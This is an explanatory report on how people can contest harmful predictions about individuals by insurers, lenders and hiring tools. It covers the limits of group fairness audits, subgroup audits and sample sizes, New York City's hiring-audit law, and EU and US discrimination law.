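# Contesting harmful predictions about individuals when no protected group is affected

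## How a prediction can harm one person without harming a protected group

Individualized predictive harm is a loss that a person suffers because of a prediction about them, whether or not any protected group is worse off on average. The prediction usually comes from a statistical model, a program that finds patterns in the records of many past customers and applies them to a new one. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, car insurers to estimate whether a driver will make a claim, and online shops to estimate how much a visitor will pay. Much of the debate about these models concerns discrimination against women, ethnic minorities and other groups that the law protects. But a model can produce equal average results for men and women and still cost a particular man or woman a lot of money without a good reason.

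### From driving data to a premium

A model calculates its prediction from features, which are measured facts about a person. In car insurance, many features now come from telematics, the recording of driving behaviour by a car, a device or a phone. *Usage-Based Insurance and Telematics* (Cappelletti, 2025), a study note for trainee actuaries whose text dates from 2016, lists distance, speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration, aggressive cornering, time of day, location and type of road. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against the carmaker General Motors covers several of the same events and the radio stations a driver listens to. The device or the insurer filters the data, and the insurer then condenses it into features such as the number of hard-braking events per hundred kilometres.

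The model turns the features into a score, often an estimated probability. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the steps for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Each person has true features x, and people with those features have some true probability p(x) of repaying. The bank knows neither. It has the recorded features x̃, which may contain mistakes, and an estimate p̂, which its analysts built from past data through a long series of modelling choices. It picks a threshold τ and lends when p̂(x̃) > τ. Raising the threshold means rejecting more people who would have repaid but lending to fewer who will default. An insurer sets prices in the same way, except that it may use several thresholds or a sliding scale.

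A hypothetical driver paid 900 euros a year for car insurance. She installed her insurer's phone app, which recorded her trips for some months, and a model then estimated her chance of making a claim in the coming year at 9 percent. The insurer adds 40 percent to the premium of every customer above 8 percent, so hers rose to 1,260 euros. A neighbour who scored 7.9 percent still pays 900 euros.

### What a group audit would find

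A protected characteristic is a trait such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which discrimination law forbids certain unequal treatment. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) explains that the European Union's Gender Directive bars insurers from using gender to calculate premiums or benefits. Cappelletti thinks the European Court of Justice ruling against gender-based rating is probably the main reason European insurers adopted telematics early. They had used gender as a stand-in for how young people drive, and when they could no longer do so, they invested in recording the driving itself, which helped bring in the scoring of individuals.

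In a group audit, an auditor compares a system's average outcomes or error rates between groups chosen in advance. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) reports a group audit of Italian car insurance quotes. The researchers compared the average premiums for men and women. They also compared pairs of customer profiles that differed in a single attribute and tested whether the median price difference differed from zero, once for the cheapest quote and once for the average of the five cheapest. An insurer that charged women more because they were women would probably fail these tests.

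The driver's insurer passes both tests. Suppose it has 5,000 male and 5,000 female customers, all with a basic premium of 900 euros, and it adds a 360-euro surcharge for 500 of the men and 500 of the women. The average premium is then 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 1,260 = 936 euros for each sex. The paired test also finds no difference, because the model does not use sex. If only the sex in the driver's profile is changed, her premium stays at 1,260 euros. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether she in particular should pay the extra 360 euros.

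Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a similar case involving an electricity company. The company finds that 5 percent of customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 disappear owing it about 1,000 euros, so it demands a 1,000-euro deposit from all of them. They assume that ethnicity, sex and age are distributed in this group exactly as in the whole country, so no protected characteristic predicts who has to pay. (This can't be true of age, since everyone in the group was born within seven years, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Yet 95 percent of those who pay the deposit would never have left a debt.

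The two lawyers call the example far-fetched and warn that, in real cases, harm to an individual is seldom so separate from harm to a group. Where income correlates with skin colour, a price that is higher for the poor is also higher for some ethnic groups. Models also tend to perform worse on minorities, about whom there is less data. Equal averages for men and women therefore don't rule out discrimination by ethnicity or disability, and the driver should not give up on discrimination law too early. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that a person may have a claim against a model that performs equally well across groups, and that a model that harms a group need not harm every member of it.

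According to Radboud University, legal researcher Marvin van Bekkum uses "discrimination" only for distinctions based on a legally protected trait and calls others, such as a higher premium for a certain house number, "unfair differentiation".

### Four complaints the driver might have

The driver learns little from the renewal letter beyond what she owes. Her data may be wrong, or the data may be right and the prediction arbitrary. The prediction may also be accurate but rest on something that should not count, or be accurate but used against her by the insurer. She will need different evidence in each case and should ask for a different remedy.

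The simplest complaint is that the data are wrong. Perhaps the app counted trips she took as a passenger, or logged a hard brake whenever the phone slid off the dashboard. Cappelletti notes that a phone's motion sensor is less accurate than one in a fixed device, because it has to keep adjusting to the phone's position. The driver can check the trip log against her diary, her train tickets or another passenger's word. The remedy is to correct the record and recalculate the score, but this may not help, since she still pays the surcharge if the corrected figure is 8.5 percent. Huang and Grote describe a bank that rejects a mortgage applicant over a debt-to-income ratio it recorded or calculated wrongly. An explanation such as "a lower ratio would have got you the loan" exposes the mistake only if the bank happens to mention the faulty item. They argue that it is easier for the bank to show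 applicants their file and ask whether it is right.

A prediction can be arbitrary even when the data are correct. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used the term predictive multiplicity for cases where competing models for the same task make conflicting predictions, and found large conflicts in data on whether offenders will reoffend. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes the individual as the one harmed when the outcome depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution happens to use. The driver's insurer might have built a second model, just as accurate overall, that put her at 6 percent. Nothing in her driving would then explain why she pays 1,260 euros and not 900. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such a conflict as a reason, by the decision maker's own standards, to reverse a decision. But to show the conflict, she would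 need the rival models and their outputs for her, and she has neither. She can still ask the insurer to set the score aside and assess her some other way.

A model's pattern may also fail to fit one person for a reason that she can name. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not hold for him. The driver might similarly show that most of her hard braking happens at one badly designed junction where braking hard is the safe thing to do. She needs a fact the model lacked and an explanation of why it matters. Saying that she will never have an accident is not enough, because even if the estimate is perfect, about 91 of every 100 drivers with her score will make no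 claim this year, and all of them could say the same. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses everyone in a postcode where 80 percent of residents pay their bills late. The lender also refuses the 20 percent who pay on time, and non-discrimination law does little to address that error.

Now suppose the score is accurate, and driving after midnight pushes her over the threshold because she is a nurse on night shifts. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) reviewed ten telematics programmes and found that all ten used hard braking and almost all used the time of day. It said that using the time of day could raise premiums for low-paid workers who have no say over their hours, but it did not measure whether this happened. Outside telematics, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that some Dutch insurers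 charged more for car insurance when the customer's house number included a letter. In the United States, drivers with clean records and excellent credit paid an average of $470 a year for the legally required cover, while the same drivers with fair credit paid $701, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023).

The insurer will reply that these facts predict claims. It has a better argument for telematics. Cappelletti points out that driving behaviour is in the customer's control and bears directly on accidents, whereas age and gender are only proxies. That argument is stronger for speeding than for night shifts, where it is poor. The public does not accept prediction as a sufficient excuse either. Kiviat's nationally representative survey in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* found that Americans drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even when told that the data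 predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. But public disapproval alone does not give the nurse a legal claim. She has to show that night driving changed her price, and then find a rule against using it. Correcting her file would not help, because the remedy is to remove night driving from the calculation, probably for every customer. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of dispute aside, since it challenges the decision maker's norms rather than its beliefs about the person.

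The last complaint concerns the purpose of the prediction. A risk-based price depends on the expected cost of serving a customer, while a demand-based price depends on a prediction of how much the customer will pay before leaving. Suppose the driving data supported a premium of 1,080 euros, and the insurer added the other 180 because a separate model predicted, correctly, that she would renew without comparing offers. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, separates two reasons why a person may be willing to pay more. If the driver stays because she values this insurer's service, the price reflects her preference, which hurts her but can increase economic efficiency. If she stays because she wrongly believes that every insurer charges the same, the insurer is exploiting her mistake, which hurts her more and may also reduce efficiency. Bar-Gill thinks legal intervention may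 be needed when sellers exploit such mistakes.

The insurer cannot answer this complaint by showing that its prediction is accurate, because a more accurate prediction of how unlikely she is to switch would only let it charge her more. Her driving log is also irrelevant. As evidence, she would need quotes for customers who pose the same risk but are more likely to leave, or the insurer's own pricing files. The remedy is a refund of the 180 euros or a rule against using predictions in this way.

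An insurer may respond to any of these complaints by advising the driver to brake gently, avoid driving at night, or shop around. This is recourse, which means accepting a decision as valid and changing one's circumstances to get a different one. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong or unjustified to get it reviewed and reversed. Recourse may save the driver money next year, but it doesn't change this year's premium, and it requires her to make the changes even if the fault was in the insurer's data.

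### Losses that many people share without knowing it

If the app counted bus journeys as her own driving, she may be the only customer who loses money. If the model raises the price for everyone who drives after midnight, she shares the loss with strangers. In the invented example, 1,000 customers each pay a surcharge of 360 euros a year, or 360,000 euros in total. Hiring a lawyer and a statistician would cost any one of them far more than 360 euros. Together they could afford both, but they have no way of finding each other. Women or members of an ethnic minority can usually recognise that they have something in common, and associations exist to speak for them. An algorithmic group consists of people whom a model scores alike because of some mixture of braking, postcode and driving hours. Its members have no name for themselves, and next year's model may group them differently.

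Many people will not know that they have lost anything. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) reports a survey in which 56.9 percent of respondents had never knowingly experienced online price discrimination, while 4.3 percent had experienced it often or very often. More than 72 percent leaned towards prohibiting it. The survey could not measure how many of the 56.9 percent had paid a personalised price without noticing, because a shopper sees one price and has nothing to compare it with.

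Some drivers of General Motors cars were harmed in this way. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that the company had recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, and had sold data on their hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies without proper consent. Insurers used the agencies' reports to refuse cover and set rates. Some customers did not know they had signed up for the feature that collected the data. One driver, Temieka Clay, found out only because an insurer turned her down and its letter suggested that she check her file at the data broker LexisNexis. WSB-TV reported that the file held 603 records from her Chevrolet Camaro. These scattered complaints were treated as one case only when a regulator stepped in. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for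 five years and requires it to let US consumers request and delete their data for twenty years. The order does not bind the insurers that had already used the data.

Even a person who knows about the loss may find that no law clearly forbids it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm* sorts the harms of automated decisions by whether they fall on individuals or collectives, and by whether they are illegal or merely unfair. One category covers individual harms that are unfair but have no illegal counterpart, and the report cautions that these may not be ready for legal remedies while society disagrees about them.

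The rest of this report explains how someone in the driver's position can get a harmful prediction reversed, and whether an audit could have caught the harm beforehand. It starts with what a group audit measures and what it cannot detect, because the insurer will probably offer its audit as a defence. It then covers whether discrimination law applies after all, and what data protection law allows a person to see and contest. The next part covers evidence on whether the prediction is wrong for this person, whether the company treated similar people alike, and whether an equally accurate model would have given a different result. Insurance prices are covered separately because they have their own rules. The report then turns to joint claims, regulators and bans, for losses too small or too well hidden for one person to pursue. The last part covers how an auditor could find harm to individuals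 in frontier AI systems, the products that companies build on the most capable general-purpose models.

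## What a group audit measures and what it cannot detect

How much a group audit proves depends on the auditor's choices, so anyone challenging a model should look at those first. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide 2,000 loan applications, half from men and half from women.

### From applications to a gap

The auditor first chooses the groups, and this choice determines most of what the audit can find. The auditor then has to find out who belongs to which group, which many companies don't record. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions and named missing information about protected groups as one of five problems on which investigators need help from researchers.

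Outcomes are harder to get. The lender's records show which approved applicants repaid, but not whether the refused applicants would have, so the auditor has to estimate that, perhaps from how they repaid other lenders. An insurer has better data, because its claims records still cover drivers who pay a surcharge unless they leave.

Once the auditor has the groups and outcomes, they pick a fairness criterion, compute the gap between the groups, and test whether chance could explain it. If a lender approves 80 percent of applicants and treats men and women identically, an audit with 1,000 applicants per group would still show a gap of up to 3.5 percentage points about 95 times in 100. If the auditor looks only at people who would default, with 200 in each group, that margin can grow to almost 10 points. A small audit that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have included too few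 people to detect one.

### What each criterion can find

Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves them, and S be their group, 0 or 1. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of criteria, each with a common test.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

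This test is good at finding unequal access to loans. It needs no repayment data, so it still works when outcomes are missing or distorted by past prejudice. But it doesn't measure who deserved a loan, so a lender that refused 200 men and 200 women by lottery would pass.

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

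A group audit can test whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group, as when a lender refuses 15 percent of the women who would have repaid but only 5 percent of the men who would have. The auditor should report the gap among repayers and the gap among defaulters separately. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also give a formula that averages the two, but gaps of +10 and −10 percentage points would average to zero.

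Predictive parity requires that an approval mean the same thing in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = 1)

If 97 percent of approved women repay but only 90 percent of approved men do, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. The auditor can calculate these repayment rates from the lender's own records, because the rates cover only people who got a loan. For the same reason, they provide no direct information about the people the lender turned away.

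A model can pass one fairness test and fail another. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20 percent for each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match how often it rained. The mayor of the rainy city can still complain that her city's dry days were given an 80 percent chance of rain, while the other city's dry days were given 20 percent. Her complaint has the same form as a failed equalized-odds test, even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. When two groups repay at different rates, a lender can usually find some criterion on which it looks good, and a critic can find one on which it looks bad. It therefore helps to know which criterion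 the auditor chose, and whether the auditor chose it before seeing the results.

Correcting a model that fails a group audit can also create new harm to individuals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that strict parity between groups often requires treating similar individuals differently. If the lender sets a lower threshold for one group to equalize approval rates, it may approve one applicant and reject another from a different group with nearly the same score.

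### Two lenders' models with the same audit

Now suppose that the groups repay at the same rate, so that the model can pass all three tests. In each group of 1,000 applicants, 800 would repay and 200 would default. The lender's model refuses 80 of the repayers and 120 of the defaulters, which gives the following counts for the men and again for the women:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
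|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The gap between the sexes is zero on every measure. The lender approves 80 percent of applicants of each sex, including 90 percent of those who would repay and 40 percent of those who would default. For each sex, 90 percent of the loans it makes are repaid.

The lender's analysts have also built a second model. It refuses the same 120 defaulters in each group but a different 80 repayers. All the counts in the table stay the same, and so does every rate an auditor could calculate from them, including the overall accuracy of 84 percent. But in each group, the second model approves the 80 repayers whom the first refuses, and refuses 80 whom the first approves. Across both groups, the choice of model determines whether 320 people get a loan, a fifth of all the applicants who would have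 repaid.

The auditor can't find these people by collecting more data of the same kind, because there is no gap for a larger sample to reveal. A count of the repayers the lender refused doesn't identify them. To find them, the auditor would have to run both models on the same applicants and compare the results person by person. Established measures of such disagreement belong with the evidence on rival models.

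### Auditing many more groups

A defender of group audits could reply that men and women were the wrong groups to compare. If most of the 160 repayers whom the first model refused work night shifts, an auditor who compared night workers with day workers would have caught the problem. The defender might therefore propose checking every group anyone can think of.

An audit that checks one trait at a time can miss disparities that affect combinations of traits. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a model that approves only Black men and white women. The model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and then sex finds no disparity, although it refuses every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice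 of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can happen without bad intent, since standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data in their experiments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often passed the tests on single traits but still left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

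Their remedy is a subgroup audit, in which the auditor specifies a large family of groups, such as every combination of protected traits, and searches it for the worst violation. For each group g, the auditor multiplies the group's share of the population, α, by the difference between its approval rate and the overall approval rate, β. The model passes if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

for every group in the family, where γ is a tolerance the auditor sets. Kearns and colleagues define a similar test for false positive rates.

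An auditor can search for such a group by training another model to predict the lender's decisions from the protected traits alone. In the gerrymandering example, neither race nor sex alone helps predict who gets a loan, but together they predict it perfectly, and the rule that the second model learns describes the mistreated group. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is computationally as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing when there may be no rule that fits perfectly. No fast method is guaranteed to solve that problem in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well at it in practice, though, and on a dataset about crime in US communities the researchers trained a model with approximately equal false positive rates across every group definable by a weighted combination of 18 protected attributes.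 An auditor who finds a mistreated group with such methods has real evidence, but the methods may also miss a group that exists.

The test's guarantee also depends heavily on group size. Suppose the auditor sets γ at 0.01. A group that makes up 10 percent of applicants can then have an approval rate up to 10 points away from the average. If a group makes up 1 percent, or 20 of the 2,000 applicants, the lender could refuse everyone in it and the model would still pass. The gap from the average would be 80 points, and 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, which is below γ. The audit also wouldn't cover night workers, because Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes and the auditor in their model doesn't see the other features. Someone would have to decide beforehand to include working hours among the attributes that define groups.

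Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from calibration, which means that among people given the same predicted risk, the event happens about as often as predicted. A lender's predictions can be calibrated and still be unfair. Suppose half the residents of a poor district each have a 95 percent chance of repaying a loan, and the other half each have a 65 percent chance. The lender assigns them all the district average of 80 percent and approves only applicants above 85. Its predictions are calibrated for the district as a whole, since about 80 percent of residents would repay, but it rejects even the applicants with a 95 percent chance of repaying.

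Multicalibration requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large family. If some simple rule using the lender's data, such as two years of rent paid on time, picks out the reliable half of the district, the lender can no longer give them 80 percent. The groups may overlap and need not be defined by protected characteristics, so night workers could be one. The algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are off by more than a permitted error, corrects them, and repeats until it finds none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this barely reduces overall accuracy, if at all, which makes it hard for a lender to refuse on the ground that its predictions would become less accurate.

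The multicalibration guarantee covers averages within groups that are large enough and identifiable from the recorded data. It would not help the vegan man with thalassemia unless his condition were in the hospital's file and the family of groups included a large enough group of patients like him. Two multicalibrated models can also disagree about a single applicant, as long as each model's errors average out within every group in the family.

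Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that requiring accuracy for every conceivable group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. Once the outcomes are known, a critic can always collect the people who did better than predicted and call them a group, but they may only have been lucky. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about the people a model got wrong, because any imperfect model is unfair to them by construction. A person who claims that a model mistreats people like her should therefore define the group by facts available at the time of the decision, preferably before looking at its members' outcomes.

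### How many people a group needs

The reply also runs out of data. The usual formula for the number of people needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a group's rate of about 10 percent to within 2 points, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 865 people (3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0004). An insurer with 10,000 customers could fill at most 11 groups of that size. Three yes/no features make eight groups, which would all be large enough if customers were spread evenly among them. Four features make 16, too many for every group to reach 865.

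Twenty yes/no features, a small number for telematics, make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, or cells. To have 865 people in each, the auditor would need about 907 million people, roughly twice the population of the European Union. Customers also aren't spread evenly across cells, so the common cells would fill up while most of the rare ones stayed empty. The auditor would be able to draw conclusions about people with the most unusual combinations last.

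Even 865 people per cell would be too few to settle the hypothetical driver's case. Her score is only one point above the surcharge threshold, so with a margin of 2 points, people with her features could belong above or below it. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,460 people per cell, and a margin of half a point requires about 13,830.

Kearns and colleagues remark that a very large number of groups is not much of a statistical obstacle. That is true for estimating what share of the whole population is both in a given cell and refused, but not for estimating the refusal rate within the cell, which is what its members would want to know. By a standard bound, about 22,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the first quantity to within 2 points for all 1,048,576 cells at once. This is accurate enough for the product α × β, which is tiny for a tiny group whatever the lender does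 to it. But an average cell holds about a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of the population, and more than 97 percent of the cells would contain nobody from the sample, so the auditor could not estimate their refusal rates from it.

An auditor who tests many groups will also raise false alarms. If a model treats 1,000 groups identically, tests at the usual 5 percent significance level will flag about 50 of them. A stricter level removes most of these false alarms, but the auditor then needs more people in each group to detect a real gap.

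Better sampling can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs when the auditor can choose which cases to test. In an audit of a hate-speech detector built on a language model, *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measured one gap between groups to within 0.02 with 144 queries, where ordinary stratified sampling took 5,956. This reduction applies to a gap between two groups that the auditor has already named.

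### The groups that New York City's hiring rule requires

A law that requires an audit also has to specify which groups the auditor must compare. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's rule on hiring software, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, as the first of its kind in the United States. The law forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Under the city's definition, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

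The auditor must compare groups by sex, by the racial and ethnic categories that US employers already report to the federal government, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Checking these combinations would catch the gerrymandering in the example from Kearns and colleagues. The auditor does not have to compare people by age or disability, or by working hours or any other pattern a model might pick up.

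For each category the auditor computes an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the rejected candidates could have done the job, so the lottery example applies here too. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. That can mislead when an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, since two categories can have the same share above the median but very different shares in the top 5 percent.

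The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Readers may compare the figure with the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a substantial difference. But Chien and colleagues note that the agency behind the guidelines calls this only a rule of thumb.

Impact ratios are unreliable for small groups, even in the City of New York's own worked examples. In one, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. This is the lowest ratio among the combined categories and the only one below 0.8, but selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may also exclude them from the ratios because they make up less than 2 percent of the data. The published summary must then explain the exclusion and still give their number and selection rate. In the other example,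 a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the combined categories have between 4 and 20 members. Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. With so few people, their underlying rate of scoring above the median could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent.

The rule also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A tool could select 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women for warehouse jobs, do the reverse for office jobs, and show equal rates once the auditor combines the two. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

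Enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was due to start on July 5, 2023, according to CIO Dive, but it has been weak so far. In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that it had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The complaint figures are unreliable. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, whose staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline and found that 75 percent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller called the enforcement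 "ineffective", and the department accepted most of the recommendations.

The department has since become more aggressive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

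Tougher enforcement would produce more and better audits, but they would still be audits of groups. An employer that breaks the law owes the city up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A rejected candidate gets none of that money, and the law doesn't entitle her to a new decision. She is entitled to notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool, including which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. If the employer hasn't published the type and source of the data it collects, she can ask in writing and should normally get an answer within 30 days. The notice must also tell her how to request a different selection process, though the employer doesn't have to provide one. She keeps any right she has to sue under other laws.

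## Checking whether discrimination law covers the case

Discrimination law is the first of those laws to check, even when the company's audit found no gap between groups, because the audit may not have covered the group that does worse. If the person can show that the prediction puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the company has to justify its practice.

### Finding a link to a protected group

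Suppose the hypothetical driver works nights, and her insurer applies the surcharge to 500 men and 500 women out of its 10,000 customers. Suppose 2,000 of the customers belong to an ethnic minority whose members often work night shifts, and 300 of them pay the surcharge. That is 15 percent of the minority, against 8.75 percent of the other customers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Late-night driving is acting as a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that stands in for a protected characteristic.

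A proxy can also be a combination of harmless facts. In another version of their electricity example, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius suppose that 90 percent of the people who share a certain car model, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. The company demands a 1,000-euro deposit from them and 100 euros from their neighbours, 95 percent of whom are white. The company may not know anyone's skin colour. A company could pick such a combination on purpose to hide discrimination, but the two lawyers think it probably happens more often by accident.

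A claimant does not always have to belong to the protected group. Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, cite the case of a woman who is refused a mortgage because of her neighbours' race. EU law can cover this kind of harm by association. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination after an electricity company installed its meters out of reach throughout her mostly Roma district.

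Combinations of protected traits need a separate check, as the gerrymandering example showed. Mann and Matzner draw on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who pointed out that discrimination specific to women of colour is hard to prove with statistics because the data may not exist or may cover too few women.

### What a claimant has to prove in Europe

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The EU's directives, which member states must turn into national law, list every justification a company may offer. A company can justify direct discrimination based on ethnicity only by showing that the trait is a genuine requirement of the job or that the measure makes up for past disadvantage. For age, an employer can also justify direct discrimination by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

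Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, but she must make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that the company must answer it. That evidence can be hard to get. The driver would need surcharge rates by ethnicity, and even her insurer may not have them, because EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity.

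If she gets that far, the insurer can still justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue any legitimate aim. Pricing by risk is a legitimate aim, and driving after midnight may well predict accidents. Her best argument is probably that the insurer doesn't need to use the time of day. If it could predict claims about as well from speed and braking on those night trips, it would have trouble explaining why it charges for the hour itself.

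The directives cover ethnicity in many settings, and sex both at work and in the supply of goods and services. They cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. A driver whose braking pattern reflects a disability therefore has to look for a national law that covers disability outside employment.

### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

US lawyers call direct discrimination disparate treatment and indirect discrimination disparate impact. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) sets out the steps of an impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The worker must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the worker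 can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. Such a rule may exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if the business needs it.

The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act cover discrimination in housing and credit. Neither these laws nor Title VII covers car insurance premiums, so a US driver would depend mostly on state law to contest a premium.

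Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision makers it was written for, though many scholars think it works badly for algorithms. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes the statistics cleaner. Anyone with access can run it again with altered inputs, or test an alternative and measure the difference. It is also a single process, whereas a manager's decision mixes stated criteria with mood, habit and prejudice. The claimant only has to show that the model's results differ between groups, so nobody has to look inside it. An employer that can't explain its model will find it harder to prove that the model is necessary.

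In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court threw out a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the plaintiffs could not point to a common practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff had applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. The court described the software as a "unified policy" and in 2025 gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

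Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm rejected them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send in fictitious applications and then sue, requiring companies to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to audit those outcomes.

### US enforcement in late 2026

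Federal agencies, however, are moving away from disparate impact liability. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) traces the change to Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The department says an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the worker must prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer. A model that predicts job performance even moderately well would probably count as useful.

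The opinion would also narrow the purpose of disparate impact. According to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the department sees it as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. This purpose is a poor fit for accidental proxies, where there may be no intention to find. It also creates a difficulty for Kim and Eisler, who rely on it as common ground with sceptics but also stress that an algorithm has no motives. If so, the only intent left to uncover is that of the people who built or chose the algorithm.

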